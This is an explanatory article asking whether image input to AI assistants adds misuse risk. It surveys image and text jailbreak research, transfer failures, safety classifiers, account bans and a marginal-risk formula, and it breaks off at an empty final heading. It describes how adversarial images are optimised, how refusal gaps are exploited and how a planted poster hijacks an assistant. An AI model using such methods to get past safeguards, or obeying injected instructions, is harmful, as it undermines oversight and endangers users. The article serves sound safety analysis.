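# Does public access to AI assistants that can see images add new misuse risk?

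## What is a vision-enabled assistant, and what does extracting knowledge from it mean?

A vision-enabled assistant is a chat assistant that accepts images, and sometimes video, as well as text. A user can photograph a circuit board or a page of Portuguese, ask about it in ordinary words, and get a written answer. The feature has been in wide public use since OpenAI released GPT‑4V in 2023 (*GPT‑4V(ision) system card*, 2023).

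By late 2026, image input is a standard feature of AI assistants. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini models all accept images, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes safety tests on requests that combine a picture with text. These are hosted models, which run on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and users reach them over the internet. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, also called weights), run the model and alter it. Some of the strongest open-weight models also read images. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released the weights of its flagship model in November 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis lists text and image input on its *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page and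 ranks the model among the leaders. Other open developers have been slower to add vision, and KrASIA's *Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 expose widening divide over native multimodality* contrasts DeepSeek's model with Moonshot's on this point.

### How a picture reaches the model

A language model does arithmetic on vectors, which are lists of numbers. Software splits a typed question into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each. A picture has no tokens to look up, so software must convert it into vectors another way before the model can process it with the text.

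The technical report *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes how a model built to run on a user's own device processes images. The software cuts an image of 448 by 448 pixels into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes a grid of 32 by 32, or 1,024 patches. A vision encoder, a separate network with about 1.8 billion parameters, turns the patches into vectors that represent what the picture shows. The next step merges each two-by-two block of neighbouring vectors into one, which leaves 256, and a small adapter converts these into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes these 256 visual tokens and the tokens of the user's question as a single sequence. A larger picture produces more visual tokens, up to 4,096.

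After that point, the two kinds of token go through the same layers, which Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) call the backbone in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*. In the models they trained at Meta and New York University, the visual tokens come first, and the calculation for each later text token uses everything before it, including the picture.

Some recent models, including Google's Gemma 4 12B Unified, have no visual encoder. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) describes this model's input stage, which merges patches of 16 by 16 pixels in groups of nine, so each visual token covers a square of 48 by 48 pixels. A light projection feeds these tokens to the language model, which has to learn to interpret images as well as text.

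### Where the knowledge sits

Most of what an assistant can tell a user about a subject such as chemistry comes from the text in its training data and is stored in the backbone's parameters. Someone who wants to know whether a plant is poisonous to cats can type its name or send a photograph. With a photograph, the assistant must first recognise the plant, but the information about its toxicity comes from the same parameters either way.

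The relative sizes of the vision encoder and the whole model make this plausible. NVIDIA's documentation for Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, lists a vision encoder of 401 million parameters in a model of 2.8 trillion. The encoder is about one part in 7,000 of the model, which leaves little room for a second store of knowledge.

An experiment by Brown and colleagues is also consistent with a division of labour in which the encoder processes images and the backbone supplies knowledge. They took a model without an encoder and enlarged its backbone by 0.4 billion parameters, the size of the missing encoder. Its scores rose on language benchmarks, which include tests of science and general knowledge. Its scores on questions about images did not improve, and stayed well below those of a model that used the same number of parameters for an encoder. This evidence is indirect because the experiment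 compared designs, on backbones of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and did not test whether a model recalls the same fact equally well from a picture and from a sentence.

The developers of the leading hosted models publish little about them, so these models may work differently inside from open ones. *Behold Mythos!*, a news item on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, lists the architecture, parameter count and training data as undisclosed. Outsiders' accounts of how Claude processes an image are inferences from open models, though probably sound ones.

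Giving a model image input teaches it what things look like. It also widens the attack surface, meaning all the kinds of input through which someone can attack a system. If the inference holds, image input does not give the model a new body of dangerous facts.

### Refusal training

Here, an aligned model is one trained to be helpful and to refuse requests that could cause serious harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. After a model has learned from a large body of data, people write examples of good answers and rate the model's own answers, and further training adjusts its parameters towards answers that rate well. Developers also construct attacks on the model and train it to handle them properly, which is called adversarial training. This requires specific examples of failure, so attackers keep finding new failures that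 developers then have to train against.

The hard cases involve dual-use knowledge, which is useful for legitimate work but could also help someone cause serious harm. A locksmith and a burglar, for example, both need to know how a pin-tumbler lock works. Developers worry about virology and software security, where refusing every request would shut out vaccine researchers and the people who patch servers. OpenAI therefore scores its models both on responding safely to risky requests and on avoiding needless refusals. On biology prompts, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.998 out of 1 for safe responses to severe requests and 0.970 for dual-use ones. On benign prompts, it scored 0.978 for avoiding needless refusals, slightly worse than the 0.989 of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

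Refusal training changes how a model responds to requests but does not reliably delete what it learned, so a model that declines to answer can often still produce the answer. A separate family of techniques, called unlearning, aims to delete that knowledge, but Bengio and colleagues report that current versions are often not robust and can damage other abilities.

### Extraction, jailbreaks and uplift

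Suppose a theatre gives its visitors an assistant trained never to reveal the murderer in the current play. The script was in the training data, so the model "knows" the ending, but only in the sense that it can state it correctly. A visitor who gets the assistant to name the murderer has performed knowledge extraction, which means getting a model to state something it knows but was trained to withhold. The message the visitor used is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model past its safeguards.

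Jailbreaks and extraction often happen together, but one can happen without the other. A visitor might jailbreak the assistant into swearing at the director, which reveals no secret. If the script was never in the training data, a jailbroken assistant may still name a murderer, fluently but wrongly. A successful jailbreak shows that a safeguard failed, but somebody who knows the subject has to check whether the output is true or useful.

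Even a correct answer may help little if it is easy to find elsewhere. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with other resources, such as the internet. The visitor who extracts the murderer's name gets no uplift if the programme on sale in the foyer prints it. To measure uplift for bicycle repair, a researcher could give forty people a bicycle each with a broken gear, let half use a search engine and the other half a search engine plus an assistant, and count the working bicycles after an afternoon. If 12 of the 20 people with the assistant succeed and 10 of the 20 without it, the uplift is ten percentage points. Bengio and colleagues define an uplift study by this kind of comparison with a baseline. They use "marginal risk" for the risk that releasing a model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

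### The layers around a hosted model

A company that hosts a model handles every request and answer, so it can add checks outside the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes three layers in the company's approach: refusals by the model, safety classifiers around it, and later detection and disruption of abusive users.

A safety classifier is a separate automated system that screens requests and answers and can block or reroute them. Running a powerful one on all traffic would take a lot of computing power, so developers screen in stages. At OpenAI, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation touches biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower, specially trained model identifies the answer's risk category and blocks the answer if the risk is high. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors activations, the numbers inside the model as it writes. If a pattern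 looks suspicious, the system pauses the reply until a second check clears it or stops it. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a similar pairing, in which a lightweight probe of the activations screens every exchange and passes doubtful ones to a stronger classifier, adding about 1% to the computing required.

Image input changes the check on the request, which now has to process images. The check on the answer has the same task as before, because the assistant still replies in text.

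Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passes blocked requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them. Many of these fallbacks have affected harmless questions about symptoms or lab results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing.

In addition to using classifiers, OpenAI can act against accounts. When a user's activity crosses a risk threshold, the company may subject it to a deeper automated review and sometimes a manual one. It can then put the account on a stricter setting, restrict its access to biology or cybersecurity capabilities, or ban it. OpenAI hypothesizes that one leaked answer matters less than a long series of them, because someone trying to build a biological weapon would probably need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps. If so, a jailbreak that works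 once and gets the account banned an hour later is a much smaller problem than one that goes undetected for months.

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested Astra with its safeguards on, and OpenAI published the results. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones, down from 99%. It therefore failed to refuse roughly one in six of the requests SecureBio thought it should. SecureBio had noted that the earlier model's answers to such requests varied a good deal in how risky they were, so this figure is a poor guide to how much dangerous help got through.

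Developers can also adjust these layers. In September 2026, Anthropic released one model in two configurations (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of protection. Trusted access programmes similarly loosen safeguards for vetted users.

### What survives a download

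Most of this disappears when someone downloads the weights and runs the model on their own machines.

| Layer | Hosted model | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | In place | Remains, though a user can train the missing material back in |
| Refusal training | In place | Comes with the weights, and a user can train it away |
| Safety classifiers | The host can run them on all traffic | Absent unless the person running the model installs them |
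| Account review and bans | The host can cut a user off | None |
| Fixes after release | Reach everyone at once | Reach only those who choose to update |

Once a model's parameters are released, the only safeguards left are those built into them, and anyone who has the parameters can change them. Filtering harmful material out of the training data seems to hold up best. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this resisted later tampering ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may somewhat reduce useful abilities. Developers also cannot recall a released model. Hosting sites can take it down, which deters casual users, but saved copies remain.

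People can download an open-weight model and run it themselves, but many never do. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its download page. At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has, so most people who use the model probably do so through a company's servers. That company can add its own classifiers and close accounts. A determined group with money for hardware can avoid these controls by running the model itself.

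### Attacks by the user and attacks on the user

Research on image attacks covers two situations that can look similar. In the first, the user is the attacker and sends a picture, with or without text, to get an answer that the safeguards would withhold. In the second, the user is the victim. For example, someone photographs a noticeboard and asks an assistant to list the week's events, but one poster has a line telling AI systems to recommend a particular café. If the assistant complies, a third party has hijacked it. OpenAI calls this indirect prompt injection, and it can do more harm when the assistant can send email or spend money.

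The argument that image input adds misuse risk concerns users who attack an assistant's safeguards. Hijacking, in which a stranger's instructions redirect an assistant while it works for its user, is a separate problem. Developers report figures for both, and the two are easy to confuse. For example, the security firm Gray Swan ran 1,810 hijacking attacks against GPT-6 Astra in coding, tool-use and computer-use scenarios, and estimated that attackers given 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures measure how well the assistants ignore strangers' instructions, not how hard it is for a user to extract what the models know about viruses.

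## What is the argument that adding vision adds misuse risk?

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The model behind the assistant holds dual-use knowledge, some of which could help a person cause serious harm.
2. Attacks can get that knowledge out of the model, in spite of its refusal training and the filters around it.
3. Image input makes those attacks easier.
4. Anyone can use a public assistant, including people who mean harm.
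5. Therefore, public access to a vision-enabled assistant creates misuse risk that was not there before.

The first premise is probably true. OpenAI and Anthropic run classifiers for biology and cybersecurity, which they would have little reason to do if their models knew nothing dangerous about either field.

The second also has good evidence behind it, though some systems are much harder to attack than others. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, looks for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that override a system's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), AISI reported finding them in every system it tested, though this took more and more expert time for some models and some subjects. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated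 how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimate was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000.

The fourth premise is nearly true by definition, although a company can ban the accounts it catches. The claim about images and the step from the premises to the conclusion still need to be examined.

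### Where the claim about images comes from

The argument dates from 2023, when companies were preparing to add image input to text-only assistants. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, found that specially made pictures could get three open-weight models to produce many kinds of harmful content they would normally refuse. Soon afterwards, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, found that such pictures got past the safety training of every small open model they tried, while existing text attacks mostly failed.

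Both results come from older models that were small and weak by current standards. Neither team tested GPT‑4V, which the public could not yet use. Researchers have since measured image attacks on much stronger systems, and whether the claim still holds depends on those measurements.

Qi and colleagues expected images to be a weak point because an attacker can vary an image far more than a text. By their count, an image of 224 by 224 pixels can take about 10^362,507 different forms, while a text that fills the same number of tokens, written with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, can take 10^128. They called this an expansion of the attack surface and argued that every new kind of input needs its own defences, because safety training on text does not automatically protect the others. The smaller number for text does not make it safe, since 10^128 forms are also far more than anyone could check.

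Both papers contain cautions that weaken the third premise. Qi and colleagues warned that better text attacks might narrow the gap. Carlini and colleagues tested the existing text attacks on cases where they already knew that a successful input existed, and the attacks still failed most of the time. Their failures were therefore poor evidence that the models could resist text attacks. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that improved text attacks would work too. If so, the advantage that images gave attackers in 2023 was temporary.

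They described the harms they had shown as "fairly benign", and one alarming-sounding answer as "rather poor advice", probably because the model was not competent. So in 2023, an image could defeat a model's safeguards without producing anything useful, but they added that a better model might give advice that someone could act on.

### What OpenAI reported about GPT‑4V

On 25 September 2023, as OpenAI made GPT‑4V broadly available, it published the model's system card, a document describing how a company tested a model for safety. The card cites work by Qi and colleagues as evidence of a new kind of jailbreak. OpenAI wrote in the introduction that models combining text and images "expand the risk surface compared to text-based language models".

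OpenAI was using "risk" to cover more than misuse, so that statement is broader than the argument's conclusion. Much of the card concerns errors that could hurt an honest user, unfair guesses about people in photographs, and privacy. One blind tester reported that the assistant had "very confidently" described a menu item that was not there, which is a real risk of image input but not a misuse risk.

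OpenAI had opened access in stages. It finished training the model in 2022 and gave the first outsiders access in March 2023. Be My Eyes, an early partner that makes an app for blind people and people with low vision, tried the model with nearly 200 users until early August. By September it had 16,000 testers, who asked for an average of 25,000 descriptions a day. Separately, more than a thousand early testers used the model over three months, and OpenAI studied samples of their traffic. About a fifth of the sampled requests asked for a general explanation or description of an image. Others touched on medical diagnosis or on who was in a photograph. OpenAI used what it found to adjust its tests and safeguards before release.

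OpenAI also recruited red teamers, outside experts who look for ways a system can fail or cause harm. Those who tested the model's scientific ability found that it could read complicated diagrams and specialised images from research papers, and that it sometimes assessed claims about new discoveries sensibly. But it also made basic mistakes, merging neighbouring labels into terms that do not exist, missing mathematical symbols, and stating errors confidently. It misidentified several drugs from pictures of their chemical structure, although it occasionally recognised a poisonous mushroom. OpenAI concluded that the model could appear useful for some dangerous chemical work, but that its errors limited that use and nobody should rely on it for high-risk tasks.

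Although OpenAI wrote of an expanded risk surface, it did not think vision made the model meaningfully more capable in the areas that worry people most. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, it carried over its assessment of GPT‑4 without images, explaining in a footnote to the card that image input "does not meaningfully alter the capabilities for these categories". That judgement was reasonable for a model that could not reliably read a chemical structure, but it does not automatically apply to the models of 2026, which read images far better.

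OpenAI acknowledged that software that searches typed text for jailbreaks cannot search a picture, so it trained the model on requests that mix words and images and added checks on the images. In OpenAI's tests, the model then refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice. The complete system refused every request in one set of disallowed requests delivered as images, which met the company's target. These tests covered kinds of attack OpenAI already knew about, so they are weaker evidence about new ones.

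### Why "can be attacked" does not mean "adds risk"

A user who tricks an assistant into revealing harmful information about an image has found a faulty safeguard, but gains nothing if the same information is readily available elsewhere. Further testing of the assistant will not show whether it is.

The argument about vision has the same gap. Its premises are about one assistant, but its conclusion is about how the world with that assistant differs from the world without it. The conclusion follows only if people who want the knowledge don't already have an equally good way to get it.

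*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out how to fill this gap. It covers open-weight models, but its reasoning applies to any release. An analyst first identifies who might do what, and with what resources, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without the new model. Only then does the analyst look for evidence of marginal risk, consider how easily society could defend itself against the new risk, and state the assumptions. To show how people come to disagree, the paper notes that language models can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, and that the same information is on the public internet. Two researchers can accept both facts and reach opposite conclusions because only one of them compares the model with what the internet already offers.

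Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They noted that this did not make the studies flawed, but it meant the studies could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk to society. The same limit applies to the two 2023 papers on image attacks, which were designed to test safeguards and did not measure what a misuser could do without the images.

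A new technology can add risk even when compared with the tools people already have. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, where attackers already had good tools. They judged it considerable for faked sexual images of real people, because the models made it much easier for non-experts to target a particular person. They expected these judgments to change as models improved, and the software judgment, from early 2024, is now very old.

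Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, apply the same test to today's strongest open-weight models. They write that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. They report that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with such a baseline.

### Route, content and reach

"Vision adds risk" can mean three things, and the evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

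The 2023 attacks used pictures as a new route past the safeguards. The attacker wants an answer that the model could also have given to a typed question, and the picture only changes whether the model gives it. If developers closed this route, image input would add no risk of this kind.

Content is new help that the assistant can give because it sees the picture. OpenAI tested GPT‑4V for some of these abilities, such as naming a stranger in a photograph or working out where it was taken. The company trained the model to refuse to identify people, and it refused more than 98% of the time. Its guesses about location were usually no more precise than the city. People can misuse this kind of help without a jailbreak, because a request to locate a holiday photograph may look innocent.

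Reach is the number of people who can do these things. Opening an assistant to the public increases it directly, as when the Be My Eyes trial went from 200 users to 16,000. An attack can also gain reach after someone discovers it, which Qi and colleagues called "spreadability". They pointed out that one expert could make a picture that works on many requests, and that others could then share it and use it with no special knowledge. But giving more people access to an attack adds little risk if they already had something better.

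### A formula for marginal risk

A short formula makes the comparison explicit. Suppose a misuser has several options, such as typing a request to a hosted assistant, sending it a picture, or running an open-weight model at home. Each option has a value:

value = s × u

Here *s* is the chance of getting past the safeguards, from 0 to 1, and *u* is the usefulness of the answer. The scale for *u* is arbitrary, so let 1 stand for the hosted assistant's full answer to a typed question. A misuser with any sense takes the option with the highest value. Image input therefore adds risk only where it raises that maximum:

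risk added by vision = (best value with image input) − (best value without it)

The numbers in this example are invented. Typed attacks on the hosted assistant succeed 5% of the time and picture attacks 15% of the time. Both yield the same full answer, so *u* is 1 and their values are 0.05 and 0.15. Once someone removes a strong open-weight model's safeguards, its *s* is 1. It is less capable than the hosted model, so its *u* is 0.60 and its value is 0.60. A weak open-weight model has the same *s*, but its *u* is only 0.10, so its value is 0.10.

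| What the misuser can run at home | Best value without vision | Best value with vision | Risk added by vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strong open-weight model | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Only the weak open-weight model | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| No open-weight model | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

In all three rows, pictures are three times as likely as text to get past the hosted assistant's safeguards. A laboratory that measured this would get the same result in each case, but the risk added by vision would still range from 0 to 0.10, depending entirely on what else the misuser has.

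The example deals only with the route. Content changes the calculation, because a task that depends on seeing a picture may be impossible for any text-only option. In that case, every text-only option has a *u* of zero, even a strong open-weight model. If a picture request to the hosted assistant succeeds 5% of the time and gives a full answer, its value is 0.05, and all of that is added risk. Only another model that reads images could reduce the added risk, and some open-weight models can read images.

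Reach is the total of this result over everyone who might try. Suppose there are 1,000 would-be misusers, of whom 100 can run the strong open-weight model and 900 can't run any. If each makes one attempt, vision adds nothing for the 100 and 0.10 for each of the 900, which is equivalent to 90 extra full answers. If 800 of the 900 then discover that they can download a copy of the strong model with its safeguards already removed, the total drops to 10, even though the hosted assistant has not changed.

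Tse and colleagues give a reason to take that second case seriously. They sort the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four groups, from ordinary users, who do not alter weights, to organisations with resources like a developer's. Ordinary users do not need the skill to remove safeguards themselves, because a professional team can do it once and publish the result for others to run. But Tse and colleagues expect the risk from the very largest open models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, who can afford the hardware and expertise. Someone with an ordinary laptop is probably in the middle row of the table, with a smaller and less useful model. Judging how good that model is, and therefore how far open models answer the whole argument, requires evidence beyond the formula.

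Other companies' assistants belong in the baseline too. The last row of the table assumes that the misuser has access to only one hosted assistant, but FAR.AI's results show that in July 2026 some hosted models were far easier to break into than others. The formula follows the same logic as the subtitle of FAR.AI's post, "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". If typed attacks on a rival company's assistant also had a value of 0.15, adding vision to the first assistant would add nothing, even for people with no open model.

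Real values of *s* are hard to determine, partly because they depend on how long someone is willing to try. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a researcher at AISI, Davies (2025) said that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Davies also said that jailbreaking a model took 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, so a table of real values would soon need revising.

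### What the formula leaves out

The most serious omission is that a misuser can combine options. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) reports that people can produce some kinds of harmful output at much higher rates with two models together than with either alone, even when each model seems safe in separate tests. The assistant with the second-highest value can therefore still add risk. In the invented example, suppose the strong open model is worth 0.60 alone, 0.65 with a text assistant, and 0.70 with a vision-enabled one. The formula gives a marginal risk of zero, but the correct figure is 0.70 − 0.65 = 0.05.

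How much it helps to combine two models depends heavily on which two they are. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that adding a stronger hosted model to an open-weight one raised scores on a set of biology questions by between 0 and 0.47, on a scale of 0 to 1. The gain tended to be larger when the open-weight model had refused more of the questions on its own. A determined user could train those refusals away, so the highest figure probably overstates how much the hosted model would help such a user.

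Measuring each release against whatever came before can also hide how much risk has built up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases, even if each looks acceptable on its own. If the best option starts out worth 0.10 and ten releases each add 0.05, it ends up worth 0.60, though no single release looked reckless. The next developer can then correctly say that a new feature worth 0.15 adds nothing, because the best option is already worth more.

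The assumption that misusers pick the best option overestimates them. Many people will use the assistant already on their phone and never learn that a better tool exists. For them, an easy attack through a picture could add risk even when the formula gives zero. But the service they use would keep records and could ban them, and the formula ignores the chance of getting caught.

A person who gets a useful answer may still fail to cause harm. Kapoor and colleagues observed that access to information may not be the main obstacle to a biological attack, and that defences against later steps may do more good. A full estimate of the risk would multiply the formula's result by the chance that the person could carry out the rest of the plan, and by the damage if they did. A small added risk of a pandemic could then outweigh a large added risk of petty fraud.

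Finally, the formula covers only the risks of a release. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their framework also does not weigh marginal benefits against marginal risk or account for what people lose when a developer withholds a model. For GPT‑4V, those benefits included the 25,000 descriptions a day that blind and low-vision testers were requesting before the public release.

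## Are images an easier way past an assistant's safeguards than text?

In the 2023 experiments on small open-weight models, images got past safety training where the text attacks available at the time mostly failed. That advantage is not general. When researchers tried similar attacks on newer models in 2026 using both images and text, images did better in about half the comparisons. An attacker also cannot rely on an image made with a downloaded model to work against a hosted one.

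### Why researchers expected images to be weak

Images can be changed in much smaller steps than text. A grey pixel can be made slightly lighter, but there is no word halfway between "cat" and "car". Someone who has a model's parameters can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the answer, and so adjust an image step by step towards the answer they want. Searching through text is clumsier because it means swapping whole tokens. Each colour value in a pixel has only 256 levels, but the steps between them are small enough for the calculation to work.

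Refusal training was the other reason for concern, because developers mostly used typed examples to teach models to refuse. A model may interpret a picture correctly but not refuse as it would with a typed request. Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, call this a "cross-modality alignment gap". In preliminary work on the internals of open models, they found that some pictures weakened the internal signal for refusal even though the model had identified the harmful meaning.

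Most developers of leading hosted models keep the models' parameters secret, so an attacker can't calculate a picture pixel by pixel on the hosted model itself. The attacker has to calculate it on another model and hope that it also works on the hosted one, an effect researchers call transfer. Secrecy does not protect against pictures that exploit the gap in refusal training, because making them requires no such calculation.

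### Pictures built on one model rarely work on another

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, had good reason to expect that image jailbreaks built on one model would work on others. Images computed to fool one image classifier often fooled others, and another team had built text attacks on open models that also worked on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's Bard.

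The researchers tested more than 40 open-weight models. Most came from a family whose members differ in known ways, such as the vision encoder, the language model or the training data, so the researchers could see which differences mattered. They computed each image to make one or more models answer a set of harmful requests, then tried it on models that had not been used to make it. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, scored how harmful and how helpful the answers were.

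The team first attacked 30 models one at a time, building a picture for each. The picture always worked on the model it was built for, and it worked about as quickly on models with safety training as on those without. It had little or no effect on other models, even those that shared a vision encoder or a language model with the attacked one. The team then built pictures to attack eight models at once, and did this for three different groups of eight. Each picture worked on every model in its group but on none outside it.

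Only near-copies were different. In the experiments below, the attacked model typically scored about 87.5% with the picture.

| How the target differed from the attacked model | Result on the target |
|---|---|
| Same starting point, additional training data | Score rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60% |
| Same model, after three passes through its training data instead of one | About 40%, compared with about 30% without an attack |
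| Same starting point, trained in two stages instead of one | No transfer |
| Near-copy of eight models attacked together | Close to the maximum, except for the two-stage model |

The two-stage result is surprising because those models began with identical parameters and people would use them for the same things. Schaeffer and colleagues admit they have no mathematical definition of "highly similar", so nobody can use their results to calculate in advance whether two models are similar enough.

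They also say that they are not claiming transfer attacks are impossible. The other evidence they review is mostly consistent with their own. Qi and colleagues' 2023 images made other models' output more toxic but did not fully jailbreak them, and a separate team confirmed that the images transferred poorly. Another group did claim transfer between open models, but in a study that differed from theirs in important ways.

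### What this means for hosted models

Schaeffer and colleagues tested no hosted models, and the language models inside the ones they attacked had only about 2 to 13 billion parameters, so applying their result to GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 is an inference. It seems reasonable for a hosted model that no public model closely resembles. The strongest transfer required several near-copies of the target, which probably only the developer has for a model like Astra. Routine updates may also weaken an attack, since two more passes through the training data removed most of an image's effect.

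The inference fails when a company hosts a model that anyone can download, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. An attacker with enough hardware can use an exact copy of the model to design a picture, then send the picture to the company's servers. But the attacker could also run the copy with no safeguards around it, so the picture adds little. People without the hardware might gain more if the attacker shared the picture with them, though they would still have to get past any classifiers the host had added.

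In 2024, text looked like a better option than images for attackers without access to a model's parameters. Text attacks built on open models had at least sometimes worked on leading hosted ones, although Schaeffer and colleagues cite work that disputes how widely this holds. The attack images they computed on open models mostly failed even on other open models. The 2023 results suggested nearly the opposite, because the attackers in those experiments had the parameters of the models they attacked.

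### Similar attacks through both channels

Azulay and colleagues studied image attacks that work through the picture's meaning and need no access to a model's parameters. They tested four hosted models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two open-weight Qwen models. They compared each kind of image attack with a text version of the same idea. An attack counted as a success if any attempt, usually out of five, produced an answer that a panel of three AI models judged clear and usable.

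The paper's published results allow 23 comparisons between an attack made through an image and its text equivalent. The image version succeeded more often in 11 of them and the text version in 12. On average, the success rate was 0.4 percentage points higher with images, which is negligible. The paper's abstract cites a result that is far from typical, in which an attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 40.9% of the time through an image, compared with 10.7% as text. Another attack on Haiku succeeded 39.6% of the time as text, compared with 13.8% through an image.

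Marginal risk depends on how the best image attack compares with the best text attack. For Haiku, the best image attack succeeded 40.9% of the time and the best text attack 39.6%, so the 30-point gap shrinks to about one point. For GPT-5.2, the most resistant of the six models, the best text attack succeeded more often (24.5%) than the best image attack (14.4%).

Gemini 3.1 Pro is the clearest exception. The best image attack on it succeeded 48.6% of the time, and the best text attack 19.0%. Missing data may explain part of this difference, because the results for this model don't include a figure for the text attack that was most successful on both Haiku and GPT-5.2.

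The comparison may also understate the gain from images. Azulay and colleagues reran five older image attacks, and one that the comparison leaves out succeeded 45.9% of the time on Haiku. Including it would raise the gain to about six points. But they did not rerun a similar set of older text attacks, so the best text figure may also be too low.

Attack success depended far more on which assistant was targeted than on whether the attack used images or text. The most successful image attack worked 97.5% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash, while no image attack worked more than 14.4% of the time on GPT-5.2. Success rates for text attacks varied almost as widely between assistants.

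These rates could rise as models improve. Many of the image attacks failed because the model misunderstood the picture, and Azulay and colleagues warn that models with better visual reasoning may be easier to attack this way. Better refusal training could cancel this effect. The team also cites evidence that some older image attacks have become less effective against leading models.

### What developers measure

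OpenAI runs a standard test with disallowed requests that combine text and a picture, and reports the share of responses classified as safe. In September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra had generally improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in this test, and that a decline in the hate category was not statistically significant. Sol had left little room for improvement, judging by the July scores in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports scores for a new version of Sol, which the company released for ChatGPT in August and tested at its lowest reasoning setting, which it said represents the vast majority of use.

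| Category | Challenging conversations, July | Image test, July | Image test, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.982 | 0.999 | 0.986 |
| Extremism | 0.962 | 0.975 | 0.950 |
| Self-harm | 0.945 | 0.989 | 0.923 |
| Sexual or erotic content | 0.948 | 0.986 | 0.986 |

In July, Sol scored higher on the image test than on challenging conversations in all four categories. The two tests use different requests, and OpenAI built the conversation set around cases that its existing models were handling badly. The difference in scores may come entirely from the difficulty of the requests, so it does not establish that images are safer than text.

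We can also learn little about dual-use knowledge from these scores, because none of the categories covers biology, chemistry or software security. An earlier version of the test was broader. Wizwand's *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations*, a page that collects benchmark results, includes categories for illicit content and attack planning, on which the reasoning version of GPT-5 scored 98.8% and 100%. Even those categories are only loosely related to virology. OpenAI also doesn't describe the inputs as jailbreaks. A high score mostly shows that a model responds safely to open requests for things it should not provide.

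OpenAI tests jailbreaks on biology and cybersecurity, but it describes these attacks as prompts and doesn't mention images. On a fixed set of attacks, Astra refused 97.3% of those in the high-risk biology category and 91.5% of those on cybersecurity, compared with 5.8% and 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favours Astra because OpenAI built the attacks to defeat earlier models. But half of the attacks came from a model that had supplied none of the training data, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise that model's attacks.

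OpenAI's forecast of how Sol would behave with real users also doesn't cover images. Before the July release, the company took past ChatGPT conversations, excluding any that included media other than text. It had Sol write a new final answer to each and estimated how often the answers would break its rules. For example, it predicted about 8.6 violations of its harassment policy per 100,000 turns.

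For Claude and Gemini, the matched results from Azulay and colleagues are more useful than a developer's image test would be, because they also show how the same model did with text. But they cover older models, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 may respond differently.

### What tests of the model alone leave out

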